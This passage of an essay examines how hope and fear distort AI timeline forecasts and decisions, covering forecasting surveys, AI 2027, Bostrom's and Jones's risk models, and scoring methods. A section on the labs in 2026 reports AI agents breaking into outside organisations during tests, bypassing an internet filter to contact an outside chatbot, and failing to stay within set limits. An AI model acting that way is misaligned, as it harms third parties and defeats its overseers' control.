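Epoch AI scored a much more enthusiastic group, the volunteers who forecast AI progress for 2025. There were 421 of them, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their median forecasts were close on some measures and far off on others:

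| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting level in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems (1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software faults fixed on SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity tasks completed on Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks completed on OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
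| Problems solved on FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These believers' largest error was underestimating revenue, partly because the survey gave them an old revenue figure. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure of $6.4 billion, people who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8 times. These forecasters understood that growth was exponential but underestimated its rate.

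They overestimated public concern about AI, perhaps because people who worry about something expect others to start worrying too. They also failed to predict the progress on Cybench, a hacking test, because many of them thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. This second mistake had little to do with hope or fear.

One participant graded her own forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that people usually expect the opposite pattern. If a general wish for AI to succeed had driven her forecasts, she should have been too optimistic about both.

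### AI 2027 and the dispute of November 2026

The best-known recent forecast from believers is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI automates programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered this timeline plausible but faster than their median forecasts.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared the first months of its own scenario with what had happened. It estimated that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In mid-2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as AI agents that are impressive in theory but unreliable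 in practice, were on schedule.

The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the events predicted for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they delayed the whole period further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% depends on several judgements. It is an average across categories of predictions. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but the authors preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Progress on the length of programming tasks was either 66% or 104% of the predicted pace, depending on whether they used a graph they had published, which contained an error, or a corrected version. One of the worst scores was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts,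 one of the authors said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up, and only partly because it was growing more slowly than predicted.

The AI Futures Project would probably not have given itself 65% if it only wanted its scenario to come true. But its judgements could still be biased. When it moved its dates earlier in April 2026, it listed faster progress on tests as one reason. Kokotajlo had also reduced the length of task that he thought AI must handle before it could replace programmers, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier. Because he published the change, readers who think he was too easily impressed can add the six months back.

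The evidence changed again in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which describes an investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the investigation lasted 11 weeks and found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research, while people remained in control.

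Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI is now speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, they had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their model. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they now expect AI to become good enough in 2027 that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Critics have often accused this group of exaggerating, but on this measure the group had been too cautious.

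However, there are good reasons not to treat this as settled. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions. The estimate also covers only one company, and it is of the same quantity they had found so hard to estimate when they graded their scenario.

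The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts like these greatly overstate what AI can do. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their staff give to AI. At Google, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the figure was about 16 minutes after he adjusted it for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

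Some of this gap is expected, because METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, and someone who knows the particular work may be up to ten times faster. That would leave a gap of three or four times between the test-based estimates and the companies' figures, which could arise because tests are tidier than real work. But Naam also found that the length of OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, and a constant difference between tests and real work can't explain a growing gap.

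METR and Naam could both be right. An assistant that often fails at tasks longer than 16 minutes can still save researchers a lot of time, as long as they check its work. METR and Naam also studied different companies. They disagree mainly about what caused the acceleration at Anthropic. METR is confident that it didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. On the evidence outsiders can see so far, *AI 2027* is ahead of events on some measures and behind them on others.

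### Whether outsiders were right to wait

The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that so many people found METR's report surprising. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and one respected forecaster had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. But Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks before the report. Zvi adds in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that many people who changed their forecasts in November were correcting an earlier failure, because they should have believed what the companies were saying.

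The example of the witness suggests that Zvi's criticism is partly unfair. Anthropic gains from appearing to be ahead, so its word alone should have persuaded people less than the outside investigation did in November. But the criticism does apply to anyone who treated Anthropic's interest as a sign that its estimate was false, or who ignored the estimate completely, since interested witnesses are often right.

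Zvi himself thinks people may now be overreacting. Lifland and colleagues expect the research milestone in 2027, but he puts the chance of that at somewhat less than 50% and warns against plans that would fail if it came later. So people can agree that progress has sped up, and share many of the same fears, but still disagree about the date.

### Why a correct forecast can be a lucky one

If hope or excitement strongly distorted short timelines, the people who hold them should have done worse than others at predicting 2025. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every job by 2030 predicted higher test scores than people who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual accuracy scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and the average was −0.01 for people with short timelines and 0.06 for the rest. A difference at least that large would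 appear by chance about 39% of the time.

This counts against a strong bias in forecasts of next year's test scores, but we can't infer much from it about forecasts of AGI, where the evidence is less clear. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, and Lifland differ by decades on when AGI will arrive, largely because they disagree about what test scores mean for progress towards it. They could both predict next year's scores perfectly and still disagree just as much about AGI.

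A large number of forecasters can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Survey participants could give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges did, which looks like overconfidence, but on three of the five tests more than 85% did, which looks like excessive caution. Everyone who forecast revenue was forecasting the same event, so one surprising year for OpenAI and Anthropic made a large share of them wrong together. The survey covers only a handful of events, and the forecasters might have looked better or worse in a different year.

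Luck is a bigger problem when people judge individuals. Suppose 64 people answer six yes-or-no questions about AI by tossing a coin. On average, one of them will get all six right. If journalists interview only that person, readers will hear from a forecaster whose perfect record came from luck. Luck can also make a careful forecaster look wrong. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it happens, because such events should happen about three times in ten.

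For the same reason, nobody can tell from a failed forecast alone why the forecaster got it wrong. Simon's 1965 prediction was too early, as one would expect if he was hoping for success, and his twenty years fall inside the 15-to-25-year range that many AI predictors have chosen. But researchers at the time had little experience of how hard it is to get a machine to recognise a chair or walk across a room, so someone with no hopes for AI could have made the same mistake.

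## How motivated belief can distort high-stakes decisions

A forecast that puts AGI ten years too early does little harm until somebody acts on it. Someone who longs for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) may then underrate its dangers or overrate the project she works on. She may also treat its arrival as inevitable, which makes stopping seem pointless, and fail to plan for its arriving late. Yudkowsky has described making several of these mistakes.

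### Yudkowsky's reversal

As a teenager in 1997, Yudkowsky was drawing up plans for an AI. His hurry to build a superintelligence, and his faith that it would be good, rested partly on an argument that he had nothing to lose. He reasoned that if moral truths exist, a superintelligence would probably discover them, and if they don't, a world where it kills everyone is worth no less than the present one. But a superintelligence could discover what is right without caring about it, and a person who decides that there are no moral truths can still want his family to live.

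Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, recalls realising late in 2002 what his plans would have done if they had worked. He had built careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, including reasons to tolerate the risk of a fundamental mistake. If asked, he would have said he had considered the danger, but he compares himself to a teenager who knows that car crashes kill people and still doesn't wear a seat belt. He could imagine humanity dying out before the singularity, but not the singularity itself going wrong.

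His standing among AI researchers also depended on continuing his work. They respected people who had written code, or who said they needed only money to start. Anyone who said "I'm not ready" immediately lost status, and he had picked up the same attitude. When he finally changed his mind, he avoided telling himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. He refused to take comfort in never having had a program ready to run, since he had intended to write one.

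Before his reversal, he argued that if he slowed down to work on safety, someone who didn't care about safety would win the race. He came to think that people who say this can vividly imagine losing the race but not killing everyone. Even the most careful project could kill everyone if it isn't careful enough.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, disagreed in the comments. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's small group was trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer methods, so someone else would probably build the first powerful AGI. He thought people should try to make that system as safe as possible, whoever built it. Another commenter replied that speed is useless to anyone who doesn't know how to make the result safe. Legg's argument could be right even if many people use it as an excuse.

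Yudkowsky wrote his account six years after the event, as a lesson for readers, so he may have made the events seem tidier than they were. He may also have remained overconfident after his reversal. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career, though its author later wanted to drop or better defend its overall claim about how far to defer to him. Still, the account shows that someone can list a risk, argue about it intelligently, and then decide as if it didn't exist.

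### Who gains from waiting

People can also disagree about speed because they have different things to gain. Suppose that building superintelligence now would succeed with probability 0.8, and that waiting ten years would raise this to 0.9. Someone who cares only about living to see success has to weigh the better odds against the chance of dying first. If that chance is d, waiting is better when:

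(1 − d) × 0.9 > 0.8

This holds as long as d is below about 11%.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, about 620 million people will die in ten years, in a world of more than eight billion. Some of them will be children not yet born, so roughly 7% of the people now alive will die in that time. The other death rates below are rough figures for a rich country.

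| Who | Chance of dying within ten years | Chance of seeing success after waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40-year-old | About 3% | 87% | Wait |
| Everyone now alive, on average | About 7% | 84% | Wait |
| An 80-year-old | About 50% | 45% | Build now, for an 80% chance |

Suppose an 80-year-old head of government accepts these figures and orders his country to build now. His beliefs aren't biased, but he has a conflict of interest because he is choosing what suits him over what suits most people.

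Suppose instead that he persuades himself that waiting would raise the chance of success only to 85%. If that were true, people now alive would have, on average, a 79% chance of seeing success if he waited, so building now would be better for them too. His wish has changed his belief by five percentage points, and he can now sincerely tell the public that he is acting for their benefit. Price's experiment with dart throwers found biases of about that size.

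The example leaves out the possibility that another country might build the machine during those ten years, or that the time might bring no improvement in safety. It also ignores how bad failure would be. If failure kills everyone, a 40-year-old loses far more years than an 80-year-old, but if failure is harmless, people can try again. The 80-year-old may also care more about his grandchildren than about himself. People who haven't been born yet would want everyone to wait, because only the chance of success matters for them.

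It also leaves out what happens after the ten years. If another decade would raise the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.95, waiting again would benefit only people whose risk of dying in that decade was below about 5%. Today's population would be older by then, with an average risk above that. So people who sensibly wait once needn't keep waiting forever.

### Bostrom's case for hurrying

Bostrom spent much of his career warning about human extinction, so his 2026 paper surprised many readers. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive will die of something and superintelligence might cure ageing. He deliberately takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

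In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence is built and goes well, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%.

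Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers reduce the risk. These are some of the delays that maximise life expectancy in his model:

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
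| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are short when safety improves very fast, because the safety work is soon finished, and often when it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the delays. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the delays shorten again.

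In this model, people should launch once the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is how fast the risk falls. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% because that gives people an average of 40 more years of life. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%, and a risk that starts at 20% falls to it in eight months.

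But at a death rate of 2.5% a year, about 22% of people would die in ten years, three times as many as will actually die. Real death rates start low and climb as people age. With the current rate of about 0.75%, the threshold falls to about 6% and the delay grows from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since the people now alive will face a higher rate as they get older. Still, the short delays in the middle of his table come largely from treating a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old as equally likely to die next year.

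His more detailed models also consider that researchers may learn much more about safety once they have the actual system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until AGI exists, then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. He adds that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour shorter delays.

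### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient chooses the operation for himself, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence would be choosing for everybody. Häggström thinks they should first get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000.

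In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic asked readers to imagine that everyone becomes infertile but lives happily until death. Most politicians would call this a disaster, though existing people might lose nothing that Bostrom's model counts. Another reader replied that people's behaviour shows limited concern for distant generations, and cited a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

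In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. A critic there predicted that people would still quote it loosely as a case for accelerating AI development, and would remember its surgery analogy without its assumptions. A reply that appears to be Bostrom's says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and sees it as one part of a more complex position. Readers who want to live for centuries have a motive to overlook these qualifications.

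### Trading growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models AI that makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Society in the model chooses how many years to run the AI before stopping.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Another year of AI adds a tenth to everyone's consumption, at a 1% risk to all their remaining years of life. The gain and the risk balance when people value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption. If they now value it at six times, the gain outweighs the risk. As they get richer, extra goods matter less to them and survival matters more, so eventually they should stop using AI.

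When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same value, they should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times richer if they survived, with a 33% total risk of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

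Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still accept very different risks. Nobody can measure how much people would enjoy being 55 times richer, so someone who wants to go ahead can choose the convenient assumption without making an obvious error. They could also assume that AI will help people live longer, which, as Bostrom notes, greatly raises the tolerable risk.

Jones's basic model leaves out growth without AI and the possibility that a pause would make AI safer, both of which Tom Houlden explored in 2024. Both make stopping more attractive, so leaving them out makes running the AI look better than it should.

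In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) uses a simpler model and is surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent can be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Binder draws the worrying conclusion that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. Suppose a ruler would launch a system at a 15% risk but not at 30%, while humanity would do best to wait for 2%. A technique that halves the risk from 30% to 15% would lead him to launch, exposing everyone to a danger they did not face while he held back.

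### Why few people considered slowing down

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, noticed that even people who feared AI had mostly dismissed the idea of delaying it. In her telling, they spent about fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine and found it too hard. They then rejected trying to persuade people not to build dangerous ones, because coordinating that many people seemed unrealistic. She objected less to their doubts about a slowdown than to the double standard of being so ambitious about designing a machine and so unambitious about coordinating people.

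Opponents of a slowdown argued that it might mainly hold back American companies and the more careful developers, leaving reckless ones ahead. They also argued that regulators might not understand the technology, and that faster work now might make later progress smoother and so easier to manage.

But Grace also noticed motives that people would be less willing to defend. Some hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from death, and a delay that hardly matters to later generations could mean it comes too late for them. Others disliked siding with opponents of technology, found the work fascinating, or felt uncomfortable about obstructing somebody else's project. These motives could affect even people who were certain that AI was dangerous.

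Grace found that many of the objections depended on an assumption that technology follows a fixed path. She answered with cases where people had held back something valuable out of caution or for ethical reasons. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Scientists have barely pursued human cloning, and a man who edited the genes of babies in China went to prison.

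These cases refute the claim that nobody ever slows a useful technology. They are weaker evidence that people could stop AI, which many rich companies and powerful governments want. The vaccine ban also shows that caution can lead to deaths. Grace didn't claim to know whether slowing AI was right, and she warned that she was describing only her own part of a large community. Her main point, which is hard to dispute, was that people should think about the option before rejecting it.

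### What the laboratories did in 2026

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This position is close to the argument Yudkowsky abandoned in 2002.

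The new condition could still be reasonable. Bostrom thinks a pause by the leading developer is one of the better kinds, because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a rival catches up. But he says any current lead is a few months. A company that pauses only when it is well ahead may therefore never pause, however dangerous its systems become. Since the company benefits from continuing, outsiders have reason to check how it decides whether its lead is large enough.

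Later in the year, both leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, did stop some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

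In September an OpenAI agent got around an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) then reported that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set.

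These decisions suggest that wishful thinking doesn't completely control the companies. A delayed release costs money, and OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at the time. But the pauses mostly followed events that nobody could interpret as harmless. Engelmann and colleagues found that people misread threats most when the evidence was ambiguous, so a company might respond well to a break-in and still underrate a danger that hasn't yet caused one. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after identifying it as the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level for hacking.

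Company leaders also called for a slower pace. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he proposed outside evaluators working within the companies, industry-wide agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman agreed, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", while Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

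Earlier in the year Häggström had worried that Amodei's ambition, more than money, would drive him to press ahead at full speed. Amodei's public call to slow down is evidence against this, but not strong evidence. Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators, which would slow it down the least, and ten days after the essay it launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. A company near the front can also benefit if everyone slows down. But Amodei may have been right that one company can't usefully slow down alone. Outsiders will learn more from whether he accepts a binding limit that also applies to Anthropic.

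### What campaigners can get wrong

Campaigners for a pause can make the same mistakes in the other direction. Suppose the true risk is 20%, but a campaigner has come to believe it is 50%, and safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year. In Bostrom's table, the best delay is eight months for a 20% risk and more than nine years for a 50% risk. Over 500 million people would die in the extra time. Superintelligence might have saved only some of them, but she may be ignoring all of these deaths.

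She may also overrate her own project. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. It could move the work to military programmes or less careful countries. If chips keep improving during the pause, progress could be sudden and dangerous when it ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting. Someone who has spent years trying to win a pause has a motive to avoid thinking about these risks, which people who want AI quickly have a motive to exaggerate.

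Accusations of bad faith can replace arguments about these risks. In November 2025 the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced he was joining Anthropic, even though he believed technology like Anthropic's had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, called him a sellout and dismissed his long explanation as "grade A cope".

Carlsmith's new job presumably pays well, and Elmore benefits if people think that nobody can work honestly at an AI company, but neither motive shows whether Carlsmith's work will make AI safer. Judging that requires comparing what he can do at Anthropic with what he could do elsewhere, and asking whether his presence helps the company develop AI faster.

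### Plans for a slower future

Even people known for early forecasts usually think transformative AI could arrive late. One of Kokotajlo's forecasts implies a 28% chance that it will arrive during the current American presidential term and a 35% chance that it will arrive during the next one. That leaves a 37% chance that it will arrive after January 2033 or never, which someone who plans only for the earlier dates is ignoring.

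There are good reasons to work mainly on cases where a singularity comes early. They may be more dangerous, fewer people are prepared for them, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present. But founding an institution, training students or writing a book can take years. If a book has a one-in-five chance of appearing too late to matter, its expected value is still 80% of what it would be if it were certain to appear in time. A funder who rejects every such project because "we don't have long" is treating a 20% chance of being too late as a certainty.

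A community can prepare for several futures by dividing the work, with some members preparing for AGI within three years and others for AGI in twenty. This is harder when everybody gains esteem by working on the most urgent case. Sceptics can neglect futures too. A ministry that expects AGI in 2050 and makes no plans for it arriving in 2030 is acting as if its preferred date were certain.

### Savings, degrees and children

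Some believers aren't planning for retirement. The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) reports that Nate Soares puts no money aside for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wasn't planning for retirement either. He expected everything to be automated by then, if people were still alive. In January 2026 Musk said on the podcast *Moonshots* that people needn't worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because it wouldn't matter.

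Suppose that a unit of money saved today will be worth b units to its owner in an ordinary future, counting both investment returns and how much more she will need it in retirement. Let p be the chance that her savings won't matter, whether because everyone is dead or because everything is free. Saving the unit is better than spending it while:

(1 − p) × b > 1

If b is 3, saving is worthwhile as long as p is below 67%. A listener who gives Musk's prediction a 30% chance would get an average of 2.1 units of value from each unit she saves, so she should ignore his advice. For someone who thinks p is 95%, saving is worthwhile only if b is above 20, so Soares's choice makes sense if he is that confident. His choice is also better evidence of sincerity than Musk's advice, because Soares could end up poor, while Musk is rich enough not to need a pension.

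Someone following the rule should usually save something. The less she has put aside, the more she will need each further unit in old age, so b rises as her savings shrink. If p is 50%, she should keep saving until another unit would be worth only two units to her later. She would still save, but less than someone who gave AI no thought.

The chance that savings won't matter is also smaller than the chance of AGI. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before she retires might reasonably put the chance that her savings won't matter at 20%. AI might take her job but leave prices, rent and bills much as they are, and then she would need her savings more. People who would rather spend the money can easily make the mistake of treating the two chances as equal.

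Students face a similar choice. Forbes' *Fear Of Super Intelligent AI Is Driving Harvard And MIT Students To Drop Out* (2025) describes Alice Blair, who left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared AGI might kill her before she graduated. She became a technical writer for the Center for AI Safety. Adam Kaufman left Harvard for a job at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

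Whether such a choice is sensible depends partly on how easily the student can reverse it. Someone who takes a leave of absence with the right to return loses little if AGI doesn't come, but someone who gives up a scholarship for good may lose a career. What the student does instead also matters, because paid work experience keeps some of its value if AI progresses slowly, while a year spent waiting for the end has almost none.

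The saving rule works badly for deciding whether to have children, because people don't have them mainly for a benefit decades later. Parents and children can enjoy each other's company from the first years, even if the future is short. Waiting until the future of AI is clearer is also risky, since a woman who waits from 37 to 42 may no longer be able to conceive. Belief in superintelligence doesn't determine the choice either. Altman became a father in February 2025, and later that year he said that his children would never be smarter than AI. A person who fears catastrophe could reasonably decide differently, but she should first ask whether she would want a child if she had never heard of AGI.

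## Safeguards for forecasts and decisions

A person who suspects that hope or fear has affected her forecast can't correct it just by trying to be objective, because she doesn't know how far or in which direction it has shifted. She can use procedures that expose mistakes whatever their cause. The simplest take an evening and require nobody's permission, while the most demanding require contracts, money and perhaps laws.

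### A written self-audit

A person judging a singularity forecast can start by writing down all her reasons for believing or doubting it, then separating those that should affect her confidence in it from those that shouldn't. Wanting to see her grandchildren grow up may be important to her, but it isn't evidence about when AGI will arrive.

A researcher once posted an audit of this kind on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had become more confident that AI was a serious danger, but he still hesitated to accept that the risk was both high and fairly near. He decided that several of his reasons for hesitating should not count:

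- He enjoyed arguing against the prevailing view, and people around him ranked AI as the most important problem.
- He wanted children, and found it hard to accept that AI might be the likeliest cause of their dying young.
- It saddened him that work on AI might do much more good than the causes that had first drawn him to effective altruism.
- He found Yudkowsky's writing drawn out and bombastic.
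- He liked being proved right, and people who predict doom can only be embarrassed, since nobody will be around to congratulate them if it comes.

He kept other reasons as possible grounds for doubt: technological predictions are often too aggressive, many intelligent people disagreed with him, and stories about AI resemble religious ones. He treated these as questions for further research and ended up more confident that the danger was real.

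The exercise also exposed a double standard. He had distrusted AI experts who worried about AI because it was convenient for them to think their own subject mattered most. He had also distrusted worried non-experts because they didn't know enough, so he had a reason to dismiss anyone who was worried. A reader then pointed out that experts and novices might share a bias because both find AI exciting, and he added this to the post.

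An audit can reveal only the motives that its writer notices or a reader points out. This one mainly listed reasons for doubt, so it was more likely to reveal motives for doubting than motives for believing. A believer who audits only her doubts will tend to become more confident. She should also list what she gains from believing, and show both lists to someone who disagrees with her. One man's post is not evidence that audits make forecasts more accurate.

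### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

People find it easy to explain away a disappointing result. They can make this harder by writing down beforehand what would change their minds, by what date and by how much.

Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed a date for the whole LessWrong community to reconsider its focus on AI doom. He thought there was a real concern about AI, but suspected that some of the desperation on LessWrong came from unrelated emotional pain. If the situation in January 2028 still felt "basically like it does today", he wanted people to pause and seriously reconsider. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level, which lets the investor decide while calm rather than in a crisis.

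Valentine admitted he couldn't define "basically like it does today" and asked readers for help. One reader objected that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so about 80% of registered predictions could still come true after a quiet 2028. Another said a quiet 2028 would suggest that AGI was further away, but would give little evidence of how dangerous it would be when it arrived.

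Another reader suggested checking in 2027 and 2028 whether companies were willing to start building training systems that use five gigawatts of power. Someone else would be encouraged if progress in AI methods slowed even though programmers were using increasingly capable AI. Valentine replied that suggestions like these didn't address his question, which was what people would observe if distress, rather than evidence, were driving the talk of doom. That is much harder to test, because people can be right or wrong about the date whether they are terrified or calm.

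His condition now looks unlikely to be met, since AI agents have broken into companies and METR has found that AI development at Anthropic is speeding up. But someone who thinks the fear was always excessive could say the mood hasn't changed, and the proposal gives no way to settle the argument.

Very wide forecasts have a similar weakness. One of Kokotajlo's forecasts for superintelligence has an 80% range of 2027 to 2195. This may honestly reflect his uncertainty, but nobody alive today is likely to see it contradicted. A forecaster with a range that wide needs to name nearer events that would change her forecast. She could write, for example: "I give AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2032. If AI still fails more than one in five week-long software tasks at the end of 2028, I will go below 30%."

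People can still disagree about whether a numerical threshold has been met. Anthropic has set one for how much AI speeds up its own development, at roughly two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's November estimate, about twice the earlier pace, that Anthropic has already reached it. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Anthropic had said that week in its share-offering documents only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

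The estimate is too uncertain to settle this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. A company that wants its commitment to be binding should therefore also specify in advance which tests count, how to analyse them, and who decides.

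### Scoring forecasts

Once a forecast has a probability and a date, other people can score it. The most common method is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If p is the probability a forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, her score is:

(p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. Suppose two forecasters answer the same four questions about AI:

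| Question | Bold forecaster | Cautious forecaster | Did it happen? | Bold score | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| B | 90% | 70% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| C | 90% | 60% | No | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| D | 10% | 30% | No | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Both forecasters leaned the right way on three of the four questions. The bold forecaster did worse overall because she was so confident about question C. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

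Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters can expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 plus 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, if she says 70%. She expects 0.30 if she says 100%, and 0.25 if she says 50%.

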